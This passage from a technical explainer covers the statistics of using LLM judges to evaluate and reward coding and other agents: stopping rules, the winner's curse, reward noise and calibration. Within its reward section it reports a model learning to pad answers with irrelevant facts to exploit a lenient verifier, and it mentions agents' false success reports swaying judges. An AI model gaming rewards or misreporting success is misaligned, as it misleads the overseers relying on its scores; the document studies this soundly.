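M = P(scores so far | failure) / P(scores so far | success).

A logistic regression at each step estimates the chance of success from the scores so far, and Bayes' rule converts that estimate into M. If the base rate of success is 60% and the regression gives a 20% chance of success, M is (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 6.

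The second half sets the cutoff. For each successful run, the method records the highest M reached at any step, then chooses a cutoff that few of these maxima exceed. Using the maxima accounts for the repeated checks, and a binomial calculation adds a margin for the small sample.

For an overall limit of 10%, the study's settings allow a 9% false-alarm rate and a 1% chance that an unlucky calibration sample pushes the rate above 9%. Meeting this limit requires at least 49 successful runs in the second half of the labelled runs. With exactly 49, the cutoff is the highest M that any of them reached, and with fewer, the rule never stops a run. For an agent that succeeds 35% of the time, this means about 280 labelled runs in total.

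The guarantee assumes that the labelled runs and the new ones are independent draws from the same population, which in practice means the same agent, judge and mix of tasks. It holds even if the judge is uncalibrated or the regression is inaccurate, though the rule catches fewer failures when the judge is poor. The limit applies to the average over all successful runs, so most of the false alarms could fall on hard tasks. Users who worry more about accepting bad work can swap success and failure in the method to limit the share of failing runs that are accepted.

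Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of maths problems and general questions, with judges whose AUROCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.70. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, they set the limit on stopping successful runs at 40%. E-valuator caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones. Stopping whenever the judge's raw score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of failing runs but also stopped 60% of successful ones.

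The token savings were less impressive. On a set of competition maths problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84% of the accuracy. The best trade-off in the study was 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens. Savings might be larger for coding agents, whose runs are much longer, but the study didn't include any.

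### Why judges overrate the attempt they choose

When a judge picks the best of several attempts, random errors matter more than a constant bias. Suppose an agent writes ten patches that each have a 0.3 chance of passing, and the judge's forecasts vary around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The top forecast will therefore be about 0.3 + 1.54 × 0.15 = 0.53, even though the chosen patch has only a 0.3 chance of passing.

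If accepting bad work is as harmful as rejecting good work, the acceptance threshold is 0.5, and the team would accept a patch that will probably fail. The judge's overconfidence over all ten patches is zero, so that measure does not reveal this problem.

Real attempts differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much. If true quality has standard deviation s within the group and the independent errors have standard deviation e, the real share of the lead is on average

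h² = s² / (s² + e²).

With s and e both at 0.15, h² is one half. The highest of ten forecasts would be about 0.63, but the chosen patch's true chance of success would be about 0.46. Moving the highest forecast towards the group's mean of 0.3 by the share of the variance that is noise corrects for this, which gives 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.63 − 0.3) ≈ 0.46.

If a judge's forecasts are calibrated among attempts at the same task, they already include this correction. Calibration over many different tasks isn't enough, because a judge can achieve it just by recognising easy tasks.

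Hu and Tang measured the effect in systems where a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores better on a small set of questions. The noise came from the small number of questions rather than from a judge, but the arithmetic is the same. With 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on new ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a separate check with 16 questions, shrinking the winners' leads reduced the average overstatement from 5.0 points to within 0.6 points of zero.

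Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 fresh questions also removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Having a judge reread the winning patch would help less, because rereading would not correct mistakes the judge makes every time.

Adding attempts can make the result worse when the judge is weak, as Shum and colleagues found with some judges trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories. Each extra attempt is another chance for a bad patch to get a very high score and be chosen over a good one.

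In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) measured how much random grading errors reduce accuracy. A small language model, OLMo-2 1B, answered 512 grade-school maths questions 32 times each. Choosing one answer per question with a perfect grader gave 77% accuracy, compared with 21% for choosing at random. Randomly reversing 10% of the grader's verdicts lowered accuracy to 53%, which removed 43% of the gain over random choice.

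The loss is this large because most answers were wrong. If 2 of 32 answers are right, a grader with a 10% error rate approves 1.8 right answers and 3 wrong ones on average. A random pick from the approved answers would be right about 40% of the time.

### Using a judge as a training reward

Hou also used the same unreliable grader to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, where its errors had almost no effect on the model's final accuracy. Training with a perfect grader raised accuracy from 18% to 44%. Two training runs with 10% of verdicts reversed reached 42% and 46%.

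Part of the explanation is that training averages over thousands of attempts, so random errors largely cancel. The other part is how the training method uses rewards. It generates a group of attempts at the same task and converts each attempt's reward r into an *advantage*:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes the model more likely to produce attempts with positive advantages and less likely to produce those with negative ones. If 10% of verdicts are reversed, the average reward is 0.9 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong one. The reversals shift and compress the rewards, but right answers still get higher rewards on average, and the formula removes both effects.

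Systematic errors are more dangerous because the model can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. When Hou rewarded answers solely for using the correct format, the model used that format in 97% of its answers but achieved only 16% to 30% of the possible gain in accuracy.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors in a setting where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to name the facts that made a set of access rules allow or block an action. Training with the exact reward raised the average score on new rules from 0.73 to 0.87.

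They then tried a reward that checked only whether the named facts were enough to settle the decision, without penalising irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant facts, in one case naming eight when three mattered. This reward rose to 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67. Before training, the researchers had tested each reward on pairs of explanations, and this one scored the worse explanation higher in 21% of pairs. Another imperfect reward, which couldn't distinguish between some related facts, made that mistake in only 3% of pairs, and training with it gave true scores of 0.84 and 0.81.

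With a reward that checked only the final decision, the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps. Nearly every attempt got the decision right, so in those steps all the attempts in a group had the same reward and every advantage was zero. A judge that forecasts only from a task's difficulty would cause the same problem, because it would give every attempt at a task the same score.

When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and settings, the rewards kept the same order from least to most damaging, but the amount of damage changed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for code. When a 4-billion-parameter judge provided the reward for short Python programs, its scores kept rising after the programs had started to get worse. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final pass rate was 86.9%, close to the 88.4% from training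 on real tests. The study did only one training run with each judge.

### SWE-RM and the case for calibration

Shum and colleagues' comparison of two early judges is the best-known evidence that calibration matters for rewards. The judges were about equally good at picking the best attempt, but training improved steadily with judge A, which had the higher AUROC and lower ECE, and collapsed with judge B. In a sample of eight bugs, judge B often gave successful attempts low scores and failed ones high scores.

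They then varied the training data to find out what makes a good judge. Every judge was based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. Training on more trajectories made the judges better at picking attempts, but the gains were small beyond about 25,000. Calibration and the separation between good and bad attempts kept improving past that point. A judge trained on 500 trajectories had an expected calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of a judge trained on 100,000.

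They also kept the amount of data fixed and changed the ratio of successful to failed trajectories. These are the results when the judges assessed attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max:

| Successes to failures in training | AUROC | ECE | Bugs fixed by the chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
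| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

The ratio of successes to failures in the training data hardly affected ranking or picking, but the worst expected calibration error (ECE) was more than four times the best. A likely reason is that a judge trained mostly on failures learns to predict failure. A 2:1 ratio gave the best calibration for Qwen3-Coder-Max, which fixes 67% of these bugs, the same as the share of successes in the 2:1 data. Matching the agent's success rate can't be the whole explanation, though, because 2:1 also gave the best calibration for the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which fixes 52%.

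The amount of text a judge could read mattered more for picking trajectories. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, a judge could score only 12.5% of them, and its picks fixed 67.4% of bugs. With 256,000 tokens, it could score them all, and its picks fixed 74.4%.

The final judge, SWE-RM, was trained on about 100,000 trajectories. Picking from 32 attempts, it raised the share of bugs fixed from 51.6% to 62.0% for Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Max. As a training reward, it worked best combined with tests. The combined reward was SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, plus 1 if the attempt passed the tests, 0 if it failed or −0.5 if it was unfinished. An agent trained on this reward fixed 54.8% of bugs, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. It also scored 1.5 to 2.5 points higher than the tests-only agent on four other benchmarks. A poorly calibrated judge trained on only 5,000 trajectories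 gave results 8 to 15 points worse than tests alone.

These experiments don't separate the effects of calibration and discrimination, because Judges A and B differed in both and in their training data. Judge A learned from a 2:1 mixture of attempts by several agents on bugs from several collections. Judge B learned from a 1:4 mixture of attempts on bugs from a single collection, all by agents other than the one it would assess.

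There is also reason to doubt that calibration was the main cause. Shum and colleagues argue that miscalibrated scores bias training, but their derivation leaves out the advantage formula they used in training. Suppose a judge gives four attempts scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The formula turns these into advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 could be far worse calibrated but would produce the same advantages.

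Miscalibration can still affect training if it distorts the judge's scale unevenly. It can also affect training if the judge's score is added to a test result, because more widely spread scores then have more influence on the total. But a judge that overrates some attempts in a group and underrates others also ranks them badly, so judge B's lower AUROC is the more likely cause of the collapse. Applying Platt scaling to judge B and training again would test this directly, because Platt scaling improves calibration without changing AUROC.

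### Correcting for a new base rate

A judge that is calibrated for one agent may not be calibrated for the next. The simplest case is a change in the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds of success equal the base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the work. If only the base rate changes, then

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

A forecast of 0.8 that was calibrated at a base rate of 0.6 has odds of 4, and the base-rate odds are 1.5. If a new agent succeeds only 30% of the time, the base-rate odds fall to 0.43. The new forecast odds are then 4 × 0.43 / 1.5 = 1.14, a probability of about 0.53. With an acceptance threshold of 0.8, a previously borderline patch should now clearly be rejected.

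The same formula might have corrected the forecasts of the judges that Shum and colleagues trained mostly on failures. Going from one success per eight failures to two successes per failure multiplies the odds of success by 16, which raises a forecast of 20% to 80%.

The correction assumes that the new agent's successes look to the judge like the old agent's successes, and its failures like the old agent's failures. E-valuator assumes less because its limit on false alarms concerns only successful runs. A change in the base rate alone doesn't invalidate that limit, but a change in how successful runs look can.

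### Frozen judges and new agents

Li tested whether a judge's errors stay the same when the agent changes. All 35 coding agents in the main study used the same simple framework, mini-SWE-agent, but different models and settings. Before collecting any verdicts for the main analysis, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Three judges assessed each pair, giving 60 comparisons between the judges' verdicts and the test results.

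The share of failing patches that judges accepted varied widely between agents. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one agent's failing patches and 69% of another's, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate ranged from 7.5% to 95%. Judges accepted more good patches from stronger agents, but the share of failing patches they accepted rose faster, so they became worse at telling the two apart. If a judge accepts 85% of an agent's good patches and 69% of its failing ones, an acceptance multiplies the odds of success by only 1.2.

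How often judges accept an agent's failed work also depends on which tasks it fails. On the coding tasks, judges were less likely to accept a failing patch if many other agents had solved the task. But on a set of 1,106 web-browsing runs, they were more likely to accept a failed run if another agent had succeeded at the task.

Li also tested whether the agent's closing message explains the false acceptances, by randomly adding it to some of the patches. The three judges' acceptance rates for failing patches changed by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 percentage points, none distinguishable from zero. Advani had found that false reports changed some verdicts on customer-service runs. The results may differ because a judge that can see the patch relies less on the agent's account, or because Li used the agents' own messages rather than ones rewritten to claim success.

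The judges ranked the 35 agents fairly well overall but tended to exaggerate improvements. Claude Opus 4.5's solve rate was 4 points higher than Claude Opus 4's, a difference that could be due to chance, but the judges put it at 10 to 16 points. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, a judge's verdicts showed a statistically significant improvement that the tests did not confirm, and in 3 others the verdicts missed an improvement that the tests confirmed.

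The worst mistake came from customer-service conversations. By the benchmark's check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on retail tasks was 9 points higher than GPT-4o's, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o almost 18 points ahead. The company policy said that an agent shouldn't write to the customer and use a tool in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. GPT-6 Sol was told to judge whether the agent had followed the policy, and it was arguably right about that, but the benchmark checks only the final state of the database.

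### What a small labelled sample can repair

A tempting solution is to measure a judge's errors on the old agent and use them to correct its verdicts on the new one. If the judge accepts a share b of good work and a share a of bad work, the corrected success rate is

(acceptance rate − a) / (b − a).

Suppose the judge accepted 80% of the old agent's good patches and 60% of its bad ones. The new agent succeeds 70% of the time, but its failures are slightly more convincing, so the judge accepts 65% of them. The judge therefore accepts 75.5% of the new agent's patches. Correcting this with the old agent's rates gives an estimated success rate of (0.755 − 0.60) / 0.20 = 77.5%. The more convincing failures add 1.5 points to the acceptance rate, and dividing by 0.20 turns this into an error of 7.5 points.

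In Li's coding data, this correction made 59 of 60 comparisons worse. The average error in the difference between two versions rose about fivefold, from 3.8 to 19.5 points. In simulations where a judge's errors didn't depend on the agent, the error rose by an average factor of 1.7, so most of the increase in Li's data came from real changes in the judges' errors between agents. The problem may be smaller for better judges. For Claude Opus 5.5, which judged only part of the data because of an outage, the error rose from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

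Labels for the new agent's work are much more useful. Li recommends choosing tasks at random and finding the true outcomes of both versions on them. The judge's verdicts on all the tasks can then refine the estimate:

difference = D + w × (J_all − J_labelled).

D is the true difference on the labelled tasks, J_labelled is the judge's estimate of the difference on those tasks, and J_all is its estimate on all tasks. The weight w should be small if the judge is unreliable. If D is 3 points, J_labelled is 8, J_all is 10 and w is 0.3, the estimate is 3 + 0.3 × (10 − 8) = 3.6 points. Because the labelled tasks are a random sample, the judge's bias appears in both J terms and cancels on average.

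This removes the bias but adds little precision. With 80 labelled tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between two coding agents was 14.9 points wide without the judge and 14.2 with it. Giving the judge full weight widened it to 19.8. Two versions of an agent mostly solve the same tasks, so only the few tasks where their results differ are evidence of which is better, and the judges were particularly unreliable on those.

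Re-scoring a fixed set of old patches helps detect changes in the judge, for example after its provider updates the model. But it can't detect that a new agent's failures are more convincing than older ones, because the set contains none of those failures.

To correct forecasts for individual patches, a team needs to know how often the judge accepts the new agent's failing patches. If the true rate is 40%, a sample of 50 failing patches gives an estimate accurate only to within about 14 points either way. If the agent passes 80% of its tasks, the team has to label about 250 patches to find 50 failures, and a better agent would require even more labels.
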